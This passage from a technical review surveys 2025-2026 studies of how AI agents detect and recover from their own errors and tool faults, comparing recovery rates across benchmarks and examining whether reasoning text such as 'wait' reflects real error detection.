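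Bang and colleagues also told agents to return to the earlier state and showed them a screenshot of it. This raised restoration by an average of 17.86 points across Linux and Windows tasks. The agents could therefore restore more states than they did during ordinary work, although with the instruction they no longer had to detect the error or work out where to return. Even with this help, no agent came close to restoring every state.

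The general-purpose models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B) gained most. Bang and colleagues suggest that specialised agents gain less because they train mainly on runs that move straight towards a goal, which may weaken their ability to go back. EvoCUA-32B's results on OSWorld fit this explanation. Given a summary of the state to restore, it succeeded in at most 4.4% of one-step detours across four settings, but it managed 14% to 20% on Windows. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the other specialised agent, restored 27% to 32% of states on OSWorld with the same kind of help, compared with 7% to 12% unprompted. A direct test of the explanation would compare a specialised agent with the model it was built from on the same detours.

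### Recovery that rescues some runs and ruins others

Bang and colleagues then added recovery on request to full tasks. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, watched for errors and chose a state to return to, and the agent tried to restore it before continuing. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 39.4% to between 40.2% and 44.3%, depending on how much of the history it received. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. That comparison had only two runs per setting, so the differences could be due to chance. But weak recovery can do damage. In one run, the agent had only partly restored a screen where it was choosing a font. A terminal window covered the font menu, yet the agent scrolled as though the menu were still open.

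A change in the average can't show how many tasks recovery rescued and how many it ruined. A gain of three tasks in a hundred could be three rescues and no losses, or 23 rescues and 20 losses. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* separates them with its pairs of runs from the same starting point. If $Y^1$ is 1 when the run with the recovery step succeeds and $Y^0$ is 1 when the run without it succeeds, the effect is

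$$\text{average of } (Y^1 - Y^0) = \text{rescue rate} - \text{harm rate}$$

In this experiment, Qwen3-14B worked on household tasks in ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through, the harness showed the model either the current observation or the one from two actions earlier. For the recovery step, the harness issued an extra command to look around. The table covers 106 tasks.

| Observation | Rescued | Ruined | Net change in success (points) |
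|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 6 | −3.8 |
| Two actions old | 17 | 10 | +6.6 |

Looking again caused ten runs to fail even when the agent had outdated information. The 95% confidence interval for the net gain runs from −2.8 to 16.0 points, so looking again may not help on average. In a separate set of 100 tasks, the net changes were 0 and +4 points.

If these estimates are right, it pays to look again every time only when the information is often wrong. With a share $q$ of outdated observations, the average effect is positive when

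$$6.6\,q - 3.8\,(1-q) > 0$$

or when $q$ exceeds about 36%. A test that starts every run from an error would miss this entirely, because it sets $q$ to 100%.

The researchers also tested why looking again helped. The full step rescued ten of 67 tasks when it came four actions after the outdated observation. Eight of those ten still succeeded when the researchers issued the same command but hid its result from the agent. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan, without the command, produced a net gain of only 1.5 points. Most of the rescues therefore didn't require new information, and an agent can evidently recover after what looks like a check without learning anything from it. Perhaps the extra turn broke the agent out of a loop. The model always chose its most probable next words, so a small change in its context could change the rest of the run.

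To use the step more selectively, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a run would do better with it, based on signs such as repeated actions and lack of progress. Over 300 new runs, this raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%. It rescued 11 runs that would otherwise have failed and caused two to fail, and it never intervened when the observation was current. A simpler rule that intervened whenever something looked wrong reached 72.0%. The difference is too small to show that predicting the outcome works better than detecting the anomaly.

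Advice can do harm too. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file a problem report in GitLab, a platform for storing code and tracking faults, while the experiment's software made some requests fail. When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it received either a list of what remained and how to proceed, or a neutral message to take one more turn. Both groups learned that their work wasn't accepted, but only the first got advice.

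With GPT-4o mini, only the advised run succeeded in two of 216 pairs, and only the neutral run succeeded in 20. In all 20, a limit on the number of requests had blocked the agent for one or five seconds. After reading the advice, the agent used none of its six tools and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, which may be why the agent stopped. In a separate experiment with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, there were no pairs in which only the advised run succeeded and 17 of 215 in which only the neutral run did, all after bursts of server errors. Gupta later tested a revised version of the advice that also gave agents information about which operations had gone through. In 192 planned runs on new tasks, this version led to 161 correct final states, compared with 142 for a neutral message.

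### Tools that fail with and without a message

When an agent exceeds a limit on requests, it gets an error message. It is harder for an agent to deal with a tool that returns a wrong answer in the usual format, such as a shop's stock system that reports a negative number of items. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of failure with a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks, each of which requires a chain of calls to simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel or converting currency. Each task has one version without faults and four versions with one fault, for a total of 2,000 versions. The fault produces either an error message or a plausible wrong result, and it either goes away after one call or persists.

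The agent didn't cause these faults, so correcting them isn't self-correction. But with a silent fault, as with text in the wrong box, the agent gets no message that anything is wrong.

Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. The table shows how much of that performance remained with faults, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that warned of tool failures and explained how to respond.

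| Model and prompt | Message, temporary (%) | Message, permanent (%) | Silent, temporary (%) | Silent, permanent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

With the ordinary prompt, both models failed on silent faults nearly every time. The warning helped a great deal, which suggests that the models can often spot a bad result if they have a reason to look for one. This resembles the jump in ReTRACE when agents were asked to restore an earlier state. However, Zhu, Ma and colleagues describe using the warning only in runs with a fault, so the experiment doesn't measure whether it makes agents waste calls or reject good results when their tools work.

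ToolMaze also has a recovery rate that doesn't depend on finishing the task. It is the share of runs that met the fault in which the agent responded properly, by calling the tool again after a temporary fault, finding another way, or giving up when no other way existed. Averaged over nine models with the warning, recovery was 81.4% for temporary faults with a message and 53.8 points lower for silent ones. For permanent faults, it was 38.1% with a message and 20.5 points lower without one. The gap was smaller for permanent faults because agents already struggled to find a way around the ones they knew about, not because silent ones were easier to detect.

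Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on tasks without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery. The models came from different developers and differ in many ways besides size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size. It does fit the other signs that a model can be good at a task without being good at recovering from faults.

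Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two more directly. They run each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, and measure recovery only on pairs whose normal run succeeded. In their main experiment, two small Llama models completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs. The matching run with a fault succeeded in 1,124 of those cases, a recovery rate of $1{,}124/2{,}406 = 46.7\%$. Dividing by all 2,880 would give 39.0%, but would count tasks the agents failed even without a fault as failures to recover.

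This experiment tested a lost confirmation. For example, the agent asks a server to make a payment, and the payment goes through but the reply never arrives. One of the harnesses automatically repeated any call that returned an error, up to three times. ToolMaze counts a repeated call as a proper response to a temporary fault, but here repeating the payment call can charge the customer twice. Automatic retries caused duplicate charges in 60% of trials on subscription renewals. There were no duplicate charges when each request carried a key that let the server recognize a repeat.

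## Recovery rates in natural agent runs

To measure how often agents repair the mistakes they make in ordinary work, researchers have to read through records of that work, find the errors and check whether the agent fixed each one. Tests with planted errors put every agent in the same situation, but they don't measure this rate. The rates found in ordinary work range from 2% to over 70%, largely because the researchers counted different kinds of error.

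### Finding the errors

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, which includes the airport-code run, from existing records. They selected 1,076 runs by three agents on the desktop tasks of OSWorld and 291 runs by a fourth agent on websites. After dropping runs with incomplete or inconsistent annotations, they had 986 desktop runs and 273 web runs, which together contained 1,403 errors.

Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the runs separately under the same guidelines. For each error, they recorded where it began, where the agent recognized it (if visible), where the agent recovered, and what observable state would prove the recovery. They also cited the supporting steps. A program then checked the labels for contradictions, such as a recovery that came before its error, and a language model reviewed the evidence.

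Finally, three researchers each verified every event. They could see the models' labels but not each other's judgments. Where the two models had disagreed or a case was ambiguous, the three reread the whole run and annotated it again together until they reached consensus.

Duan and colleagues don't report how often the three agreed before discussion, and people who see a label first may be inclined to accept it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, second annotators relabeled 30% of the runs by three desktop agents without seeing the first labels. They agreed with the first labels on whether the task was complete in 89% to 99% of runs, though that is easier to judge than where an error began.

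If both models overlooked an error, the reviewers may have missed it too. An error that the agent never noticed in a run that looks successful leaves much less evidence than one it repaired, because a repair changes what the agent does next. The recovery rate in ReInBench may therefore be somewhat too high.

### About half of the errors recovered

The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (51.7%). The rate was 54.8% in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. In 172 of the recoveries, almost a quarter, the annotators found no sign that the agent had recognized the error.

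| Model | Tasks | Errors | Recovered (%) | Recovered on tasks where all three desktop agents erred (%) | Unrepaired errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9 | 64.4 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9 | 52.7 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8 | – | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recovery rate, but Kimi K2.5 made fewer errors and so left slightly fewer unrepaired. All three desktop agents repaired all their errors on only 7.8% of the tasks where at least one of them did. Each agent attempted each task once, so chance may explain much of this low overlap.

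The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret because GPT-5 produced all the web runs and none of the desktop runs. The web records also lacked screenshots, so annotators could count a repair only if the text feedback or page data confirmed it.

The median recovery took two turns in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, and the slowest overall took 78. When an agent visibly recognized its error, it typically did so about one turn after the error began.

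These medians exclude errors that agents never repaired. Agents recovered from 54.8% of desktop errors, so they had repaired half of all desktop errors only after $0.5/0.548 \approx 91\%$ of the eventual recoveries, which probably took much longer than two turns. In web tasks, agents repaired fewer than half of their errors.

### Recovery and finishing the task

Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with the final result in the 727 runs that contained an error.

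| Errors that recovered | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0 |
| Some | 18.0 |
| None | 20.6 |

Runs that recovered from only some of their errors succeeded no more often than runs that recovered from none. One unrepaired error can be enough to make a task fail, and every run with partial recovery has at least one. These runs also contain at least two errors, one repaired and one not, so they may come from harder tasks.

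The 60.0% success rate doesn't show that recovery caused success, since easy tasks may produce errors that are easy to repair. In the other 40% of those runs, the agent failed even though it had recovered from every annotated error. It may have run out of turns, or the annotators may have missed the error that caused the failure.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the project that supplied ReInBench's web runs, reports a similar association. It used a language model to search 1,634 records of agents researching on the web, writing scientific programs and replicating published results. Agents that fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Here too, the runs in which agents made repairs may have been easier in other ways.

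### Whether one recovery helps with the next

Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from repairing an error and handle similar errors better later in the same run. They paired each error an agent recovered from with every error that began after that recovery, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs with errors of the same type, but in only 47.5% of the 413 pairs with errors of different types.

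Differences in difficulty would produce the same pattern without any learning. Suppose half of all errors belong to easy types, which agents repair 90% of the time, and half to hard types, which they repair 20% of the time. Of the errors that recover, $0.9/(0.9+0.2) \approx 82\%$ are then easy. A later error of the same type is just as easy or hard as the first, so it recovers with probability

$$0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.2 \approx 0.77$$

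A later error of a random type recovers only 55% of the time.

Recovery rates do differ this much between real error types. In *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents recovered from all 11 build errors but only one of six configuration errors. Duan and colleagues' attempt to predict recovery also fits this explanation. Their predictor used only the task and up to five turns ending with the error, and it was right about 75% of the time, whereas always predicting recovery would have been right about 61% of the time. Some of what determines recovery can therefore be seen before the agent tries to fix the error.

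The counting method makes the problem worse because the annotators record a new error each time one returns after a repair. An agent that makes and repairs the same error twice contributes one successful same-type pair, while an agent that does so five times contributes ten.

Later repairs also seemed faster. When an agent repaired both errors in a same-type pair, the second repair took no more turns than the first in 79.4% of cases. But this figure includes ties, which are common when most repairs take only a few turns. If every repair took one, two or three turns with equal probability, the second would take no more turns than the first 67% of the time by chance.

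An experiment could settle whether repairing one error helps an agent recover from the next. Researchers would stop a run just after the second error begins and continue it many times from each of two histories. One history would keep the first error and its repair, and the other would replace them with error-free actions that lead to the same state. If the agent recovered more often with the first history, the earlier repair helped.

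*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test advice. Its monitoring program flagged points where an agent was stuck in a loop or reasoning without support from what it had observed. From 200 of these points, the researchers continued the run once with advice and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of those without.

Ji and colleagues also found that lessons from past failures can harm an agent when they stay in its context. Removing such lessons from the advice an agent carried through every task raised its average reward on WebShop from 0.335 to 0.391. An earlier repair could also mislead an agent when the next error is different.

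### Recovery in coding agents

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotates 1,794 command-line coding runs on Terminal-Bench, 610 successful and 1,184 failed, by seven models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed them independently. The reviewers' agreement on the main labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

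In failed runs, the annotators marked the decisive error (at a median of about step 7), the point after which they saw no correct recovery, called the lock-in (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed without a message. The agent built a whole website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to add the files to the project.

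In ReInBench, by contrast, agents typically took about one turn to recognize an error. That figure covers only errors they recognized and repaired, whereas decisive errors are by definition unrepaired. Together, the two results suggest that agents mostly repair errors that show quickly.

Zhao and colleagues report that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. This figure isn't comparable to ReInBench's 51.7%, because Zhao and colleagues count runs instead of errors and leave out the failed runs, which contain all of the decisive errors.

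Similar shares of successful and failed runs contained a visible error signal (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one such signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a signal appears than on whether the agent acts on it. However, part of the gap is due to timing, because they count only responses before the lock-in. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond, while in failed runs the first signal often comes too late for a response to count.

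In 24% of failed runs, the agent noticed a problem but spent most of the steps after the lock-in trying to fix the wrong cause.

*LH-Bench* reports a recovery rate per error. In 96 runs, three commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) turned visual designs into working web pages. A language model extracted 590 errors from the run records and judged that the agents had recovered from 415 of them (70.3%). Most of the errors were failed tool calls, which usually return a message. The agents fixed over 85% of syntax, type and build errors, where the message tends to identify the fault.

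*Beyond Final Code* (2025) uses a cruder measure that needs no annotators. It searches the records of eight agents fixing real software bugs for Python error messages, and treats a message that appears more than once in an attempt as a sign of failed recovery. Across the 17 error types it lists, 19% of the messages recurred, ranging from 14% to 71% depending on the type. But agents often trigger a bug's error on purpose to reproduce it, and a message can also disappear because the agent gave up on that approach.

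In the same study, agents fixed the bug in 54.4% of attempts with no errors, 58.6% of those with one or two, and 22.6% of those with more than 20. A few errors are evidently a normal part of programming, while a long series may mean that the agent is stuck or the task is hard.

### Errors without a message

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied errors that change stored data, which often produce no error message. Ten open-weight models attempted customer-service, tool-use and everyday app tasks. A program flagged changes that departed from the reference solution, and the researchers reviewed the doubtful cases. In one case, an agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message that the change had succeeded. The researchers saved 129 such situations and had 12 models continue from them, though two skipped the app tasks.

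Without help, the models corrected the error in about 2% of continuations. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 21%. Some of the errors could not be fixed, but the researchers had found a working fix for 57 of the 129, so the models could have corrected at least 44%.

Telling the models that an earlier action was wrong, or even which action it was, left the overall recovery rate at about 2%. Describing the error and giving guidance on repairing it raised the rate to 11%. Detection was not the only obstacle, since most models didn't fix the error even when told where it was.

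The original error remained in 40 of the 84 app-task continuations that succeeded at the task, and some of these still had a duplicate payment in place.

The table compares these results with Li and Cai's rate for Qwen3-8B, which also comes from errors that the agent made itself.

| Source | What is counted | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LH-Bench* | Errors in coding runs, mostly failed tool calls | A language model judges that the agent corrected the error | 70.3% |
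| Zhao and colleagues | Successful command-line runs | The run recovered from at least one error | 71% |
| Duan and colleagues | Errors in desktop and web runs | A later observation meets the stated criterion | 51.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Loops and unsupported reasoning | A language model judges the failure resolved within ten turns | 33.5% |
| Li and Cai | Faulty steps in tool-use and customer-service runs | A language model judges that the agent later repaired the step | About 19% |
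| Dokme and colleagues | Wrong changes to stored data | The affected data meet the target for a correct repair | About 2% |

The models and tasks differ between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of error type. Still, the recovery rate per error is highest for failures that usually return a message and lowest for changes that often look successful.

### Why planted errors give lower rates

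ReInBench's desktop runs and ReTRACE, the planted-error test by Bang and colleagues, both use OSWorld tasks. Yet desktop agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors in ReInBench, while unprompted agents in ReTRACE restored the earlier state in about 1% to 27% of cases.

The recovery rates differ partly because the studies define recovery differently. Duan and colleagues count any repair made before the run ends, while Bang and colleagues count only a return to the earlier state within ten steps.

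The errors in ReTRACE and ReInBench also differ. ReTRACE uses deliberate detours and keeps only those that visibly change the screen and leave the task unfinished or wrong. ReInBench also includes small slips and loops that end by themselves.

The studies also tested different models, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors in ReInBench, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the 27% recovery rate in ReTRACE. Researchers could measure how much the definition matters by replaying ReInBench's errors and scoring each recovery under both definitions.

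Bu and colleagues used real errors in GUI-RobustEval, but took them from failed runs and chose the action that had caused each failure. This favours errors that are hard to repair. Suppose agents repair 90% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones, and both kinds are equally common. The overall recovery rate is 50%. Of the errors that remain, nine in ten are hard, so an equally capable agent that gets another chance at them recovers from only

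$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$$

GUI-RobustEval also requires the agent to finish the task. Even in ReInBench, agents finished only 60.0% of tasks when every error had recovered.

### What released models can't show about training

On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This can't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement, because the two models may also differ in size, pre-training data and supervised fine-tuning, and each faced only its own errors.

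Testing whether reinforcement learning produces self-correction requires comparing the same model before and after that training, as Li and Cai did with Qwen3-8B. Annotators could apply ReInBench's procedure to such a pair of models.

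## Does the reasoning text show that the agent noticed its error?

In almost a quarter of the recoveries in ReInBench, annotators found no sign that the agent had recognized its error, but it may have noticed the error without writing about it. An agent may also write that something went wrong without having noticed an error, only because it learned to write such sentences. Anyone who compares an agent's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning has to tell these cases apart.

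### Counting words and asking a judge

The simplest detector counts words and phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "let me reconsider". It takes very little compute, so researchers can run it on millions of records. But it also counts phrases that don't signal an error. A web agent may plan to "wait for the page to load", and a model may write "wait, let me double-check" just before confirming a correct step. The detector also misses an agent that describes its error without using any of the listed words, as in "The code is in the address bar, so I'll reopen the Delta page".

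A second language model can act as a judge, reading the whole passage and deciding whether it admits a mistake. A good judge would classify both of these examples correctly. But unless the researchers also include the environment's state in the judge's input, it can accept a false alarm as recognition, for instance when the agent says the right page is wrong. It also can't detect recognition that the agent never put into words.

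*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting effective revisions in 110 reasoning records, in which people had confirmed 62 such revisions. Detection based on simple reflection cues had an F1 score of 65.3%. This score combines the share of flagged passages that are real revisions with the share of real revisions that are flagged. Criteria that also tracked the model's answer, its evidence and the fit between them scored 80.3%. Without the evidence criterion, the score fell to 62.6%, which is lower than the score for simple cues.

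Researchers sometimes combine the two detectors. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) first searched for cue words and then had GPT-4o judge whether the model had changed its approach. The judge's verdicts agreed well with those of a majority of human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.79). But the procedure recorded no change whenever the search found no cue words, so it missed any change the model made without using one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge this and regard their counts as conservative.

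### "Aha" moments in models that answer questions

An "aha" moment is a passage in which a model stops, writes something like "Wait... let's re-evaluate" and changes its approach. The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Many readers took it as a sign that such training produces self-correction.

To test this, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained three small models with GRPO and saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 50 steps. The smallest model worked on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars aside to free one of them. The two larger models worked only on mathematics. Each checkpoint attempted every test problem eight times at each of four randomness settings, which produced over a million records.

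They call any change of approach in the middle of the reasoning a shift. An "aha" moment has to meet three conditions, which apply to a problem and a checkpoint $k$:

$$P_i(\text{correct}) < \delta_1 \;\text{ and }\; P_i(\text{shift}) < \delta_2 \;\text{ for every earlier checkpoint } i$$

$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct}) > \delta_3$$

In words, all earlier versions of the model nearly always failed the problem and rarely changed their approach, and the current version succeeds more often on attempts where it changes its approach than on attempts overall. The $\delta$s are thresholds the researchers choose.

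With eight attempts, the last condition can be met by chance. Suppose two of the eight succeed and only one of the eight contains a shift. If the attempt with the shift is one of the two successes, the gain is $1 - 0.25 = 75$ percentage points. Even so, "aha" moments accounted for only 1.79% of samples, and shifts of any kind occurred in 6.31% of records.

| Model | Task | Records with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) |
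|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.7 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 |

Over all three tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.6% of records with a shift and 16.4% of those without. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model almost never succeeded with or without a shift. In mathematics, all three models were much less accurate in records with a shift, while in crosswords accuracy was higher in those records.

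Models may also change their approach more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, mathematics attempts that changed approach were 8.3 points less accurate than those that didn't. In crosswords, they were 3.3 points more accurate, but chance could easily produce that difference.

Lower accuracy still doesn't prove that the shifts did harm. As an invented example, suppose a model shifts its approach only after going wrong, and the shift raises its chance of success from 10% to 30%. If attempts that never go wrong succeed 90% of the time, attempts with a shift would succeed far less often than those, even though shifting tripled their chance of success.

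During training, Llama's accuracy in mathematics rose from 40.2% to 48.4%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 31.0% to 35.0%, but shifts in approach did not become more frequent or more useful. These results are harder to reconcile with the popular account. Reinforcement learning evidently can improve answers without making visible changes of approach more frequent. However, the training was short, at no more than 1,000 steps, and the gains were modest.

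d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also forced models to reconsider by asking each question again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. As shares of the wrong and right first answers, these come to almost the same figure, about 23% each, and accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers had been wrong. Some answers would have changed without the cue too, since the model usually picks its words partly at random. A second pass without the cue would show how many.

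### Noticing a conflict without resolving it

Even when a model describes a problem in its reasoning, it may not act on that problem. Guo and colleagues studied this with 400 rebus puzzles, which hide a word or phrase in a picture through the shape, position or sound of its parts. Solvers often have to abandon their first reading of a clue, so the puzzles prompt more changes of mind than ordinary mathematics problems.

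Language models split each reasoning record into steps and recorded the state of the reasoning at each one: the candidate answers, the evidence used and whether the evidence fitted the answers. A revision counted as effective only if it improved this state and carried over into the later reasoning. Across 11 models, between 32.7% and 66.9% of the records in which a model explicitly noted a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards.

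Models that noticed more conflicts didn't necessarily solve more puzzles. Qwen 3.7 Plus noticed a conflict in 77.8% of records, revised effectively in 47.6% of those and solved 36.2% of the puzzles. Qwen 3.8 Max noticed conflicts in only 38.0% of records but revised effectively in 67.3% of those, and it solved 57.2% of the puzzles. A better solver may also run into fewer conflicts. Some models found a better interpretation and then dropped it. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 better interpretations it reached.

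To find out what keeps models from correcting their errors, Guo and colleagues stopped runs at a point where the model had noticed a conflict but held a wrong answer. They had the model continue from there, once with its earlier reasoning and once without. Both times, it received the puzzle and a standard statement of the evidence and the conflict.

| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer (%) | Reached the right answer (%) |
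|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Kept | 56.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Removed | 25.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Kept | 47.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Removed | 9.1 | 15.9 |

Removing the earlier reasoning made the models much more likely to abandon a wrong answer, but they mostly replaced it with another wrong one. One model answered five more of 60 puzzles correctly, and the other answered two more of 44. Guo and colleagues also ran the experiment from points where the model had the right answer (22 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 31 for Qwen 3.8 Max), and removing the earlier reasoning there led to more errors. The models' own reasoning therefore seems to make them keep their current answer, whether it is right or wrong.

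In another version, each model made three independent attempts and then chose among the results. Without its earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus found the right answer on 16 puzzles instead of eight, but it chose that answer on only ten of the 16. Noticing a conflict, finding a better answer and choosing that answer are separate abilities, and a sentence such as "this doesn't fit" is evidence only that the model noticed a conflict.

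Neither d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro nor Guo and colleagues tested models in an environment that responds to actions. A model working on a rebus sees the same picture throughout, while an agent gets a new observation after each action, which may reveal a mistake or supply the missing information. The anchoring may well affect agents, since Letta's command-line agents also did worst when given the full record of an earlier failed attempt.

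### Reasoning that ignores the situation

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent's reasoning depend less on its situation, which *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls template collapse. The agent still produces varied text, but it would write much the same things in any situation. Text that doesn't depend on what has happened can't be evidence that the agent noticed an error.

Researchers who watch for degenerate reasoning usually measure entropy, the variety of the text. Wang, Gui and colleagues split that variety into two parts:

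$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is everything the agent has read before it starts to reason on a turn, and $Z$ is the reasoning. $H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning over all situations. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is the part of that variety that depends on the situation, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety that remains when the agent faces the same situation repeatedly.

Suppose two agents each have four stock sentences and meet two situations equally often. The responsive agent reserves two sentences for each situation and picks between them at random. The template agent picks at random from all four, whatever the situation.

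| Agent | Total variety, $H(Z)$ | Depends on the situation, $I(X;Z)$ | Remaining variety, $H(Z \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Template | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The usual entropy measures track $H(Z \mid X)$, so they would give the template agent the better score.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it with a matching test that needs no outside judge or list of words. They take a batch of inputs and the reasoning that the agent wrote for each. For every piece of reasoning, they calculate its probability under the model given each input in the batch, then check whether the probability is highest for the input that produced it. If the reasoning ignores the input, the test identifies the correct input only by chance, which is $1/64 = 1.56\%$ of the time with 64 inputs.

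The agents trained on Sokoban, FrozenLake, WebShop and several other tasks, and most started from Qwen2.5-3B. In the tracked runs, matching accuracy fell early, before success did, while the remaining variety stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best measure based on matching had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so more varied reasoning was, if anything, associated with slightly worse results.

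A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and it doesn't show that responsive reasoning caused the success. The settings that varied between runs included a filter on the training tasks, which raised both matching accuracy and success. The filter alone could explain the correlation.

The proposed cause is a reward signal that is weak relative to regularization. Standard training combines the reward signal with regularization terms, which keep the model close to its earlier self and its output varied. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the advantages are small and the reward signal is weak, but the regularization is just as strong. Such updates push the reasoning for every input in the same general direction. In the experiments, the reward part of the update grew with the spread of rewards within a task, while the regularization part stayed constant. Four agents were also each trained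 only on tasks from one quarter of the range of reward spread. The smaller the spread, the worse the agent performed and the less its reasoning depended on the input.

The remedy is to skip tasks whose rewards vary little. Before each update, the trainer ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. DAPO uses a milder form of this, keeping only groups with both successes and failures. The table gives each agent's best success rate during training.

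| Model and algorithm | Sokoban, unfiltered → filtered (%) | FrozenLake, unfiltered → filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with images | 65.0 → 77.0 | 19.5 → 79.0 |

Filtering usually helped, but its benefit in FrozenLake disappeared when the researchers made the moves almost entirely random. Rewards then differed mainly by luck, so a large spread in rewards no longer identified the tasks the agent could learn the most from.

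The matching test measures whether reasoning depends on the input in general, not whether it responds to errors. An agent that begins every thought with the name of the current page would pass easily, even if it never noticed a mistake. To adapt the test, researchers could use pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the last action was an error, then check how often the reasoning matches the correct input, with 50% expected by chance. They would also have to mask details copied from the screen, such as "SEA" in the address bar, because an agent can repeat them without registering that they are wrong.

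### The same agent with and without an error

A simpler test measures only how often an agent backtracks after an error and how often it backtracks after a correct step. In a made-up example, suppose one step in ten is wrong.

| Agent | Backtracks after an error | Backtracks after a correct step | Share of backtracking that follows an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Selective | 60% | 10% | 40% |

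A study that measured backtracking only after errors would give both agents the same score, even though only the selective agent detects errors. The habitual agent backtracks just as often after correct steps as after errors. Most of the selective agent's backtracking is still unnecessary, because correct steps are so common.

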